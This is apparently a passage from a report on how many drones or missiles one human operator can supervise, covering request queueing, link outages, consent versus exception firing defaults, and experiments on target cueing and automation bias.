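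People are also poor judges of what they can finish before a deadline. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a simulation from one version of their maze game, and it predicted reasonably well how changes to the display and the robots' autonomy would affect results. They also describe how 64 players behaved near the end of the eight minutes. Players with eight robots sent too many into the maze late in the game, then rushed in the last minute to get them out, often too late, even though the display warned them that time was running out. A swarm commander who can choose how many drones to launch may likewise launch more than they can handle.

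*Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, by Bertuccelli and Cummings, describes the laboratory experiment that most closely matches confirmation requests. Thirty-six people each directed six simulated drones while a new target appeared every 30 seconds on average. When a drone reached a target, the person had to find it in an aerial photograph. In one version, they had to commit to an answer before moving on. In another, they could put a difficult photograph back in the queue, and after 25 seconds the software suggested doing so. In a third, the software put the photograph back after 25 seconds whether they agreed or not.

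The model predicted that people would correctly find 58, 53 and 55 per cent of the targets in the three versions, and they found 54, 53 and 51 per cent. The results were close, but individual scores varied so much that a sample of this size could have missed a moderate error in the model. For the voluntary version, Bertuccelli and Cummings also had to give the model the rate at which people had put photographs back.

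People found only about half the targets although they were busy less than half the time, within the 40 to 70 per cent that Bertuccelli and Cummings regard as acceptable. Low utilisation therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. Part of the loss came from misreading the photographs. People who had to commit to an answer located the target 73 per cent of the time, compared with 80 and 78 per cent when they could return photographs to the queue. The improvement seems to have come from leaving hard photographs alone, because the error rate rose from 23 per cent on the first look to 42 per cent on the second and 63 per cent on the third. A returned photograph was also unavailable for 15 seconds, which would use up half of drone 14's window.

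Every photograph contained a target, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a hurried person would approve a farmer's truck as a military one. This is a serious gap if the task is to judge strikes.

The models also differ on how extra time affects accuracy. In Bertuccelli and Cummings's data, people were less likely to be right the longer they searched. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) instead assumes that the chance of a correct decision rises along an S-shaped curve with the time allotted. Both can be true, because the photographs that take longest are usually the hard ones, while more time on any one photograph still helps up to a point. An operator who judged each truck in five seconds would shorten the queue, and the table would show nearly every answer on time, but more of the answers would be wrong.

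### When the link fails

A vehicle's request can't join the operator's queue until it reaches the operator, and the answer then has to get back to the vehicle. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) studies this as a planning problem, with ground vehicles passing through tunnels that block radio. Its measure, communication distance, is the time before a message can reach a vehicle, including any time needed to restore contact. The distance is almost zero for a vehicle in the open and counts down as a vehicle in a tunnel approaches the exit. If a vehicle gets stuck inside, the distance seems infinite until another vehicle turns back and comes within range.

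If all the vehicles enter the tunnel together, the operator loses contact with all of them at once. Nickerson and Skiena therefore suggest sending them through separately, or spacing them so that one outside can relay messages to the rest. Drones could use relays too, but a jammer, unlike a mapped tunnel, can move and may cover the whole group.

Software can keep a mission going during a communications blackout. *GURU* (2026) cites trials in DARPA's CODE programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes with communications and GPS unavailable. But the commander couldn't have stopped an aircraft while its communications were down.

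To add lost contact to the worked example, suppose the link is down 40 per cent of the time and, whenever it is down, stays down for another 60 seconds on average. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of a jammed link. If the lengths of outages follow an exponential distribution, the share of requests that find no link for the whole 30 seconds is:

0.40 × e^(−30/60) = 0.24

So about 24 per cent of requests expire before the operator can see them, however few drones there are. Another 16 per cent start while the link is down but get through before the window closes, which leaves the operator less time to answer. When lost contact is counted as well as queueing, the share of missed deadlines rises from 22 to about 45 per cent with 4 drones, and from 54 to about 68 per cent with 11. The true figures would be higher, because this calculation assumes that the link stays up once it returns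 and that delayed requests don't arrive together.

Message delay leaves the operator less time to answer, even when the link never breaks. If messages take five seconds each way, the operator has 20 seconds instead of 30, and the share of late answers rises to 37 per cent with 4 drones and 66 per cent with 11. Restricting transmissions to fixed times can be worse than a slow link. An operator who can transmit only once a minute, as in the Swarmer system, would miss half of all 30-second windows even if they made every decision instantly.

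Late messages also describe a scene that has changed. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 800 metres in a minute, and the people near it may have changed too. The operator can allow for this only if the request shows when the drone took the photograph. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulation of two drones and a ground robot defending a coast against an intruding drone. The software dates each interpretation of a sensor reading from the time of the reading, since otherwise a late camera confirmation would look fresh. But it dates a confirmed threat from the moment it creates the record, so a threat based on an image about two seconds old still gets a full ten seconds of validity. Two seconds may not matter, but after a minute's outage the same practice would make an old photograph look new to the operator.

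When the link returns, the held-up requests arrive together. With 11 drones in the worked example, a one-minute outage affecting the whole group leaves about three requests, or 41 seconds of work. New requests keep arriving, so the operator has only 31 per cent of their time for the backlog and needs more than two minutes to clear it. With 15 drones, clearing it takes about 15 minutes. Some of the waiting requests have already expired, and an operator who starts with the oldest will spend the most valuable seconds on trucks that no decision can still affect.

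Software could delete expired requests and move those that can still be answered to the front of the queue. Nehme cites a study by Mau and Dolan in which vehicles sat idle for considerably less time under carefully designed priorities than under first come, first served. Managing the queue this way would reduce the harm from the backlog, but it couldn't recover the requests that expired during the outage.

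### What happens when the operator doesn't answer

The queue and the radio link determine how often the operator misses a deadline, and the system's default determines the consequences. Borghoff and colleagues tested management by consent, in which a drone needed approval before it could intercept the intruder. A program gave the approval after a set delay, so the experiment tested timing and not a person's judgement. The system launched an interception in all 20 runs at each delay of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but in none of the 20 runs at 20 seconds.

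The deadline for approval depended on how long the evidence stayed valid. The camera could see the intruder for about 8.5 seconds, and each confirmation was valid for ten seconds, so the threat expired about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation. Any later approval had no effect. Borghoff and colleagues consider this correct, and recommend that designers set the expiry time according to how long people need to decide, as well as how often the sensors report. If a drone accepted late approvals, management by consent would no longer protect against strikes on outdated evidence.

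Missing a target can also lead to deaths. In their scenario, an intruder the system fails to intercept might be on its way to bomb a port.

To compare this with management by exception, take 100 requests in the example with 11 drones and a perfect link, and suppose the software has labelled ten of them wrongly. About 54 answers come late. If the drones need consent, they leave those 54 targets alone, including about five that were never legitimate. Under management by exception, they strike all 54 before the operator has finished reviewing them. The operator may still reach those requests later and press "reject", so someone reading a log that recorded only the decision could wrongly conclude that a drone had struck despite a veto, or that the veto had stopped the strike.

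Jamming makes the difference larger. Under consent, an enemy can prevent strikes by jamming the link, and so has a reason to keep jamming. An army can remove that advantage by switching to exception, but then attacks continue during jamming and the operator can't veto them. Nickerson and Skiena see a similar irony in vehicles that take over when their operator is overloaded, because they may do so just when human judgement is most needed.

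A dead link also prevents an operator from withdrawing an approval. One safeguard is to make approvals expire. In Borghoff and colleagues' system, an approval lasts 15 seconds, and a mission lasts 10 seconds unless the software renews it. If the camera loses the intruder, the interceptor waits at the last known position until the mission expires, then returns. Expiry limits how long an old decision stays in force, but a drone a few seconds from its target would still hit it.

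Where the drone can wait, a longer window helps under either default. If the drones in the example circled for two minutes before their requests expired, late answers with 11 drones would fall from 54 per cent to 8, and requests that expired without a radio link would fall from 24 per cent to 5. But circling uses battery power and exposes the drone to fire, and the truck may drive away. It also helps much less when the operator is already busy almost all the time. With 15 drones, 61 per cent of answers would still come too late.

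## Experiments on redirecting many missiles or drones

Queueing models need figures for how fast work arrives and how long people take to do it. Laboratory experiments can show what people do as the number of vehicles or the pace of work changes. In the main experiments here, the vehicles flew themselves and participants changed the vehicles' destinations or strike times, but somebody else had already chosen the targets. The results therefore concern assigning tasks and keeping a group running, not how well a person can judge whether a truck is military.

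### Sixteen missiles and the 70 per cent threshold

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile that can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. Operators could not redirect the earlier versions after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk could take a new target in flight, so someone had to watch the missiles and decide which to redirect. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes tests of this job with 42 US Navy personnel at a simulated control station. One screen showed the missiles on a map, with bars for the time to impact and the remaining fuel. The other showed which missiles could still change target and had a chat window.

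In busy periods, the operator had to redirect missiles according to orders from superiors and rules set beforehand. The operator also had to answer questions in the chat window, such as how many targets had been destroyed. Slow replies indicated that the operator had little attention to spare, while wrong answers indicated poor situation awareness, meaning a weak grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what would come next.

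Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and had lower situation awareness. The decline began somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles, but the experiment did not test the numbers in between.

The result for situation awareness is less certain than the others. Cummings reported no significant difference in awareness between levels of workload, and suspected that the questions weren't sensitive enough to detect one. The two findings may come from different comparisons, since workload in these tests depended on both the complexity of the scenario and the number of missiles.

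Part of the trouble came from the chat window. Participants were told repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and answering questions last, yet many answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting. Those who were still typing ten seconds after the alert tended to score lower overall. The correlation was modest, at −0.29, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it wasn't part of the original design. Still, it suggests that some people failed because the station interrupted them at the wrong moment, rather than because they had too many missiles.

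The experimenters also concluded that 70 per cent utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a significant drop in performance, and that it might help estimate crew sizes for other systems. Such a threshold is based on how much work the vehicles create rather than how many there are. In the earlier fan-out example, seven drones filled all of the operator's time. Keeping the operator below 70 per cent would reduce the number of drones to four, since 0.7 × 7 is 4.9.

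Keeping an operator busy less than 70 per cent of the time doesn't guarantee that answers arrive in time. In the queueing example, an operator with 11 drones was busy 69 per cent of the time and still missed 54 per cent of the 30-second deadlines. The threshold is more useful for warning of overload than for showing that a workload is safe. When an operator must judge urgent requests, the safe level depends on how long they have to respond and could be far lower.

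The decline with 16 missiles resembles one in air traffic control, where controllers managing 17 aircraft did worse than those managing 10 or 11. This similarity makes it less likely that the missile display caused the result. In both jobs, the controller handles routes and conflicts but doesn't fly the vehicles. However, airline pilots can question a bad instruction and avoid a hazard on their own, while missiles can't. The comparison supports a rough range for how many vehicles one person can manage when they need only occasional new directions, but not when the operator must review images from drones and make decisions about them.

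*Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* nevertheless gives 16 craft as the human limit for simple tasks, based on work on air traffic control and remotely piloted vehicles, while stressing that the number depends heavily on the complexity of the task. If the figure comes from the missile experiment, it is the number at which people were already doing badly, and a planner looking for a workable load should start lower.

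### Four drones at two speeds

In an experiment at MIT, people became overloaded with only four drones. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, recruited 12 people aged 20 to 42. Nine were air force officers or officer trainees, and nine had some flying experience. Each had 90 to 120 minutes of training, followed by two half-hour sessions. (This is the simulation that supplied the waiting times for the revised fan-out equation.)

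The drones flew planned routes to attack 19 targets. At each target, the drone had a ten-second window for arming its weapon and then 20 seconds for firing. The plan changed seven times in one session and 13 times in the other. A new target might appear, a drone might have to return to base, or headquarters might cancel a target. In the faster session, two or three changes sometimes came within a minute.

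Mitchell and colleagues gave each participant one of four kinds of help, so only three people used each:

- Table: each drone's targets and deadlines as text.
- Timeline: the same information as coloured bars, one row per drone.
- Workload warnings: the timeline, with highlights on periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggestions for moving a deadline.
- Automatic firing: the timeline, with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

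Pace made the clearest difference. Participants failed to destroy about 6 per cent of targets in the slower session and 26 per cent in the faster one, calculated from the miss rates that Mitchell and colleagues list for each target. They had the same four drones in both sessions, and the routes were about equally difficult. They also rated their workload higher and took longer to answer messages in the faster session.

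Some operators could no longer keep up, but only in the faster session. They either gave up on one drone or kept trying to manage all four. One man got confused about where to send drone 2 and eventually gave up on it. It circled for more than seven minutes and missed its last three targets, but he kept two of the other drones on plan. Another operator kept trying to manage all four after leaving one circling for nearly five minutes. He then left a second drone idle and sent it through a defended area, and missed targets with the other two. His results improved greatly once he stopped trying to hit targets with the drone he had first left circling.

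Giving up on one drone was the better choice here, but it would not help if that drone were carrying out an attack that should be stopped.

### The warning that made overload worse

The workload warnings, which were meant to spread out the work, had the opposite effect. In the slower session, people scored similarly with all four kinds of help. In the faster one, people with the warnings scored significantly lower than people with automatic firing and were less aware of what their drones were doing.

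The software advised operators to ask headquarters to move a deadline. Cummings and Mitchell explain in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a request was almost certain to succeed 15 minutes before the deadline and had no chance just before it. Operators kept asking until the last moment anyway. When a request succeeded, it usually changed the arrival times at later targets, and the suggested fix for one busy period could create another. One participant made 41 requests in a session, compared with an average of about 12.

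Mitchell and colleagues think the highlights drew people into trying to perfect the whole schedule when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. The timeline also held their attention for too long. People with the plain timeline or the warnings often flew drones straight through defended areas shown on the map. Some tried to fire at a target and only then found that the drone was circling a different one. People who had only the table couldn't easily see distant problems, so they didn't try to solve them. They did better than Mitchell and colleagues had expected.

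This account is plausible and is based on watching the sessions as well as on the scores. But only three people used each version, so one person who kept asking for delays could lower the whole group's result. Mitchell and colleagues expect the result to depend on details of this version, such as its failure to show how uncertain the predictions were. They favoured the plain timeline as the only version without a serious drawback.

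### Consent and exception

In the MIT experiment, the version with automatic firing used management by exception. In the other three, a drone reached its target and circled there until the operator told it to arm and fire.

People with automatic firing had the highest scores and the shortest delays. They also had more time to watch the map and noticed more of what happened on it. But they answered messages no faster than people with the table, who had far more to do. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping track of software that acts by itself also takes effort.

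The most serious mistake was destroying a target after headquarters had removed it from the list. A red message and a sound announced each removal, but participants made the mistake eight times, seven of them in the faster session. That session normally had three removals, so the 12 participants handled about 36 in total and made the mistake on roughly one in five.

People using the table, who had to press the fire button themselves, struck the most cancelled targets, though the differences between the four versions were not statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these users had settled into an automatic routine of scanning and firing. The order to hold fire also tended to arrive shortly before the deadline. The report's summary singles out management by exception for these errors, and Mitchell and colleagues did see complacency in people who let the software fire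 without watching it closely, but the count doesn't support blaming management by exception alone. Having to press a button didn't ensure that people checked whether the target was still valid, which is the main safeguard consent is supposed to provide.

People with automatic firing did not rely on the veto either. They correctly cancelled an attack 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, although this took more steps. Counting only vetoes in a system like this would underestimate how often people intervened.

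Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four drones with decision aids of varying reliability. In the first, by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), management by consent gave better performance and situation awareness than either manual control or management by exception. The second found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell object that both studies applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission together, which makes it hard to tell where the automation mattered.

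The MIT experiment avoided that problem by keeping the flying and navigation the same in every version. But automatic firing changed both what happened when the operator did nothing and how much work the operator had, because the software took over all the routine arming and firing. No version had the software prepare each attack and wait for approval. A cleaner test of management by consent against management by exception would have the software propose identical strikes in both conditions and vary only what happens when the operator doesn't answer.

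### Why the numbers differ

The table puts these two experiments beside the maze game from the research on fan-out.

| Experiment | Vehicles | Task | Participants | Where results got worse or stopped improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy missile experiment | 8, 12 or 16 missiles | Redirecting missiles in flight and answering messages | 42 | Between 12 and 16 missiles |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 4 drones | Keeping to a strike schedule as the plan changed | 12 | With the same 4 drones, as changes rose from 7 to 13 in half an hour |
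| Crandall and Cummings's maze game | 2, 4, 6 or 8 robots | Getting objects and robots out of a maze | 12 | No more objects after 6 robots, and more robots lost |

The number of vehicles is a poor guide to the operator's workload. In the faster MIT session, 19 targets each needed one command to arm and another to fire. With 13 changes of plan, that made up to 51 tasks in 30 minutes, or one every 35 seconds, not counting messages and defended areas. Automatic firing left only the 13 changes, or one every two minutes and 18 seconds. A missile needs no commands until someone wants to redirect it, so four drones could easily have been more work than 12 missiles.

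The pace was partly the experimenters' choice. The MIT simulation ran about four times faster than real time to fit a strike lasting hours into half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the faster pace made up for the task being simpler than a real one. That may be right, but the result for four drones can't be separated from the speed at which they flew.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes an experiment in which one person supervised a network of different kinds of unmanned vehicles while a software planner revised the schedule at one of three rates. People have to work with such planners because the software is brittle, and this collaboration can itself cause a high workload. Revising the schedule more often may therefore give the supervisor more to do, even if the number of vehicles stays the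 same.

The amount of flying left to the operator matters just as much. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (2003), a University of Illinois study by Wickens, Dixon and Chang, had 24 pilots fly simulated missions in a two-drone setting. Cummings and Mitchell credit work by Wickens and colleagues with showing that automating basic flying frees attention for other tasks, and that some help with navigation and the mission is also useful. Comparing two drones in that kind of study with 16 missiles is therefore a poor way to compare the operators' abilities.

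Failure also means something different in each experiment. The MIT operators coped with four drones, even at the faster pace, if an army can accept missing a quarter of the targets, but four were too many if it can't accept striking one cancelled target in five. In the maze game, people could do fairly well with six robots because leaving some idle did little harm. These results can't be converted into a single human limit. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* similarly notes that the many experiments on operator capacity tested it in particular contexts, and that models able to predict it were missing.

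### Limits that better software would move

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the number of vehicles one person can supervise is limited, however autonomous the vehicles are, because the person has to stay aware of events. In their experiment, lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of the delay in the slower session and 72 per cent in the faster one. Participants with longer delays from lost awareness scored much lower.

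Many of those delays depended on how the simulated drones behaved. A drone that reached a target circled until the operator gave it a command, even after the time for attacking had passed, so one forgotten drone could lose seven minutes. A drone would also fly into a defended area unless the operator drew a route around it. Software could send a drone to its next target after a missed deadline, or route it around known defences, which would leave the operator with fewer things to notice. The percentages measure how often people overlooked these drones, not how many drones a person could supervise if software handled such cases.

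Training could also change the limit. Mitchell and colleagues didn't consider their participants experts after less than two hours of practice, and expected more training to reduce the delays from lost awareness. Soldiers who had used the same system for months might handle the faster session well, but they could also start responding automatically, as the table users seem to have done.

The habit of finishing a message before turning to something urgent, and the difficulty of picking up a problem again after an interruption, probably have more to do with people than with the equipment. A designer can make both happen less often, for instance by holding back minor messages, but when two drones need a decision at the same moment, the operator can still think about only one at a time.

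The missile and drone operators also gave orders to one vehicle at a time. Current swarm software can take one order for a whole group, which would remove much of the work that overloaded them, so neither 4 nor 16 is a limit on the size of a swarm that one person can task. Software could also delete a cancelled target from every drone's plan as soon as the order arrived, if the order identified the target in a form the software could match. An order to spare any building where civilians have taken shelter doesn't identify targets in that way, so while the drones were on their way, someone would still have to work out which targets it covered.

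## Experiments on identifying targets in several drone feeds

In the missile and drone experiments, headquarters supplied the targets. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory that come closer to the job of judging targets, because people had to find or classify them in images from the aircraft. The participants were military and civilian employees of an air base in Ohio. In the first three experiments they had no aircraft to direct, so they could give the images far more attention than a real supervisor could.

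### Steady hits and more false alarms

In the first experiment, 24 people watched colour video that a small drone had recorded from 150 feet above open ground with roads, trees and military equipment. One screen showed one, two or four one-minute videos at once, and a second showed photographs of six possible targets. Participants clicked on any target they saw and counted man-made objects. Each person completed 24 presentations, eight for each number of videos. Half of the presentations contained a target, though nobody told the participants this.

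People found about 75 per cent of the targets however many videos they watched. But the average number of false alarms, meaning clicks on something that wasn't a target, rose from 1.37 with one video to 2.16 with two and 4.83 with four. People also became slightly less confident in their answers.

People's hit rate can stay steady even when their judgement gets worse, since someone who clicked on every object would find every target. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, distinguishes between how well people can tell targets from other objects and how much evidence they need before they click. A person who has less time for each object may be worse at recognising targets but can still find as many by clicking on weaker evidence, which increases false alarms.

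The experimenters balanced the 12 targets across the three conditions, so each person had about four targets in each condition and found about three. On those figures, about 69 per cent of clicks were correct with one video and 38 per cent with four. If every click had led to a strike, most strikes in the four-video condition would have hit something other than a target.

This doesn't prove that people judged each object worse. Four videos showed four times as much ground but no more targets, so even someone whose judgement hadn't changed would have made about four times as many false alarms. False alarms per video fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Sending more drones over ground with few targets can therefore lower the share of detections that are right, even if the operator judges as well as before.

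### Cues that changed neither hits nor workload

Carretta and colleagues suspected that the hit rate had held up because the videos were short and contained few objects. For the second experiment, they simulated five-minute flights along city roads, and 18 people watched one, two or four of them at a time. Each drone passed 250 parked vehicles, of which ten were targets (sport-utility vehicles with an open tailgate).

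Twelve of the participants had automated target cueing, software that marks possible targets on the operator's display, in this case by drawing the corners of a magenta square around a vehicle. Six of them used a version that marked nine of the ten targets in each video and wrongly marked two of the 240 other vehicles. The other six used a weaker version that marked six targets and five other vehicles. Another six participants had no cues.

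| Cueing | Targets found: 1 video | 2 videos | 4 videos | Workload: 1 video | 2 videos | 4 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.5% | 7.6 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
| Weaker | 97.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% | 8.3 | 20.3 | 59.7 |
| Better | 97.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% | 16.5 | 29.6 | 54.3 |

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure, frustration and similar demands. Averaged over the three groups, workload rose from 10.8 with one video to 56.3 with four. The share of targets found fell from 97.5 to 90.8 per cent. Four videos contained 40 targets, so the average person missed nearly four of them. False alarms were rare throughout.

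Cueing had no significant effect on hits or workload. Carretta and colleagues give two likely reasons. The task was so easy that people without cues found 95 per cent of the targets, more than even the better software marked. The cues also appeared on the videos, so people still had to scan every video to see them. A sound or vibration might have reduced that scanning. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

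Two earlier studies that they describe, one with infrared images and one with radar, also found that cueing did not improve accuracy. The cues did make people more confident, which is a problem if an operator is about to approve a strike.

The totals also don't show whether people using the better software stopped looking for unmarked targets. With four videos, the weaker software left 16 of the 40 targets unmarked. People using it found about 36 targets, and only 24 were marked, so they found at least about 12 unmarked ones and clearly kept searching. The better software left only four targets unmarked, and people using it could have reached their total while missing nearly all of those four. To detect automation bias, researchers have to score marked and unmarked targets separately.

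### Small displays and brief views

The third experiment used real footage again, in five-minute videos. Sixteen people watched either one or four videos at a time, on displays of about 2.5 by 3.3 inches or twice that width and height. They found 78 per cent of the targets with one video and 68 per cent with four, and display size made almost no difference. The one-video and four-video conditions used different footage, so the drop might not have come from the number of videos.

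People watching four videos averaged 3.25 false alarms on the small displays and 1.87 on the large ones. They were about equally confident on both, at 4.25 and 4.27 out of five, so they don't seem to have noticed making more mistakes on the small displays. Carretta and colleagues recommend large displays, or a separate step to confirm each detection if only small ones will fit.

Targets were on screen for an average of 2.61 seconds, with a range of 0.20 to 9.92 seconds. People were more likely to find targets that stayed in view longer (a correlation of 0.525), while a target's size on the screen made no significant difference. Carretta and colleagues compare the effect of viewing time with a model by Wilson, Devitt and Maurer, in which the chance of finding a target is close to zero with less than 0.8 seconds to search and rises steeply up to about three seconds.

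The drone in this footage flew at only 22 knots, or about 41 kilometres an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour and the same height, the average time a target stays in view would drop to about one second. An operator watching four such feeds could miss a target by looking at another feed.

### Sixteen munitions and no wrong targets

In the fourth experiment, 12 men supervised simulated search munitions, which combine a drone with a warhead. They viewed still laser-radar images of each target, taken from several sides, classified the target as high or low priority, and assigned a munition to it. They authorised each attack separately in manual mode and all the attacks together in cooperative mode, where software timed the munitions to arrive at almost the same moment.

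People hit nearly everything in both modes. With 16 munitions, they averaged 15.93 hits by hand and 15.99 with the software. The only significant difference, also with 16 munitions, was that they hit slightly more low-priority targets with the software, 3.69 against 3.41.

Planning took much longer as the number of munitions grew. (The report gives no unit for these times, which are presumably seconds.)

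| Munitions | Planning time by hand | Planning time with cooperative software |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 22 |
| 8 | 61 | 36 |
| 16 | 105 | 70 |

People also reported a significantly higher workload when they had more munitions and when they worked by hand. They coordinated attacks poorly by hand. With 16 munitions, the standard deviation of the arrival times was about 27 seconds by hand and 9 seconds with the software. The last target took longer to hit in cooperative mode because the software made some munitions fly longer routes so that they would arrive together.

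In the Navy experiment, by contrast, people did significantly worse with 16 missiles. But in this one, the plan didn't keep changing, and people could study still images for as long as they needed. With the 30-second window from the queueing example, they would on average have finished planning in time only if they had four munitions and the software's help.

The hits add up to almost exactly one per munition, so there was apparently a legitimate target for every weapon. The results don't include a count of false alarms. The experiment shows that one person can assign 16 weapons to 16 targets, but not whether that person would have noticed a civilian vehicle, such as a farmer's truck, among the targets.

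### When most cues are wrong

A cueing system with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false cues if targets are rare. The better software in the second experiment wrongly marked 0.83 per cent of ordinary vehicles. Each video contained ten targets among 250 vehicles, so only two of the software's 11 cues were wrong. With one target among 250 vehicles, it would have produced an average of about two false cues and 0.9 correct ones per video, making about 70 per cent of its cues wrong.

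Targets can be even rarer for the naval personnel studied in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), who search sonar images for threats on the sea floor and may go through an entire set without finding one. The paper describes a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who see too many false cues begin to ignore the correct ones too. It cites a simulated drone task by Dixon and Wickens in which people complied less with alerts when the system had a high false-alarm rate.

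Designers can reduce false cues by requiring more evidence before the software marks a target, but then it marks fewer real targets. The search system in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) uses two confidence thresholds. If a detection passes only the lower one, the drone looks again and the operator gets a temporary alert. If the second look doesn't raise the software's confidence enough, the drone drops the detection. If a detection passes the higher threshold, the drone waits for the operator. This leaves the operator more time for the stronger detections, but the drone may drop a real target detected with low confidence before anyone has checked it.

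Recent simulations with newer image software have the same two problems. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a written request into search routes for up to five drones. It reports six cases in which a drone flew over the incident but the image software didn't report it. It also notes that a system that usually finds the incident can still leave the operator with dozens of images to inspect. No people took part in the simulations, and the paper presents its claims about operators as hypotheses.

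### Unmarked targets and false cues

Automation bias can cause errors of omission, where the operator overlooks an unmarked target, and errors of commission, where the operator accepts a wrong cue. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of image diagnosis in pathology, describes a strict way to measure commission errors by counting how often wrong software output overturns an initially correct judgement. This method excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway.

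Medical images provide some of the clearest evidence because researchers can compare marked and unmarked tumours. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed far fewer tumours when the software marked the right place. But they also relied too much on the marks, and wrong marks led to more false alarms.

One possible reason is that people stop searching once they have checked a mark, or assume that the software has found everything. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses early quitting as a reason false marks might be especially harmful, since the person wastes time on the mark and then gives up before finding the real target. A drone operator might correctly reject a mark on a tractor and then never look at the target vehicle under the trees.

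More reliable software can make people less careful. Lyell and Coiera's review of experiments on automation bias, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors from this bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people stop checking software when they almost never catch it making a mistake.

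But a more accurate aid can reduce mistakes overall, because it gives people fewer wrong cues to accept and leaves fewer targets unmarked. Operators may miss a larger share of the unmarked targets and still miss fewer targets in total.

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. Time pressure could worsen the bias by leaving people less chance to check. Studies have mostly found automation bias when people were doing several things at once, although it also occurs in single tasks that are hard to check. A supervisor of twenty drones would often be doing several tasks under time pressure.

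### Tests on cadets and service members

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

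The analysis of automation bias used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates rose to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. They suggest that military education and AI training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that the study can't prove it.

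The reported finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials is probably misleading. It would make excessive distrust a bigger problem than automation bias. But the number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. It apparently counted them as rejecting the advice, even though they had no reason to change their answer.

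Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser had been extensively tested. That would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong by chance, so the description did not indicate its accuracy. Soldiers could face a similar problem if software performed well in tests and was then used on different terrain or against different camouflage.

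The cadets judged one picture at a time and had no drones to supervise. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because they never had the chance to spot something the adviser had failed to mention.

Smith and colleagues tested a longer and more realistic search. Thirty-six service members with formal training in the task searched sonar images in four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours. Each set of images contained only five of the targets that mattered most. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets and the service members had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates matched those of systems in service, and the researchers couldn't publish them.

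With the cues, people's accuracy stayed stable as they became more tired. But they trusted the software less, and their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, which matters because commanders use the confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a threat. The cues may have helped to keep accuracy up, but the experiment doesn't show how well tired people would have done without them, because everyone did their one session without cues at seven in the morning or six in the evening, when they were still fairly alert.

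Operators may not be able to tell a good aid from a mediocre one. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) gave 22 US Army drone operators a simulated target-identification aid that was either 90 or 70 per cent accurate. They expected the operators to trust the better aid more, but found no reliable difference in trust between the groups. With so few operators, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* similarly reports that the properties of the aid and the task affected people's performance more than their trust or workload, which suggests that they may not have noticed changes in their own results.

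### How biased operators can still do better with cues

Cueing can improve the overall result even when it causes automation bias. Suppose an operator finds 70 per cent of targets without help. With cues, the operator accepts 95 per cent of the marked targets but finds only 40 per cent of the unmarked ones. (These figures are assumptions, not experimental results.) If the software marks 90 per cent of the targets, the operator finds:

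0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895

The total is about 90 per cent, even though the operator has become much worse at finding unmarked targets. If the software marks 60 per cent, the total is 73 per cent, barely better than with no cues. If it marks only half, the total is 67.5 per cent, and the operator would do better without cues.

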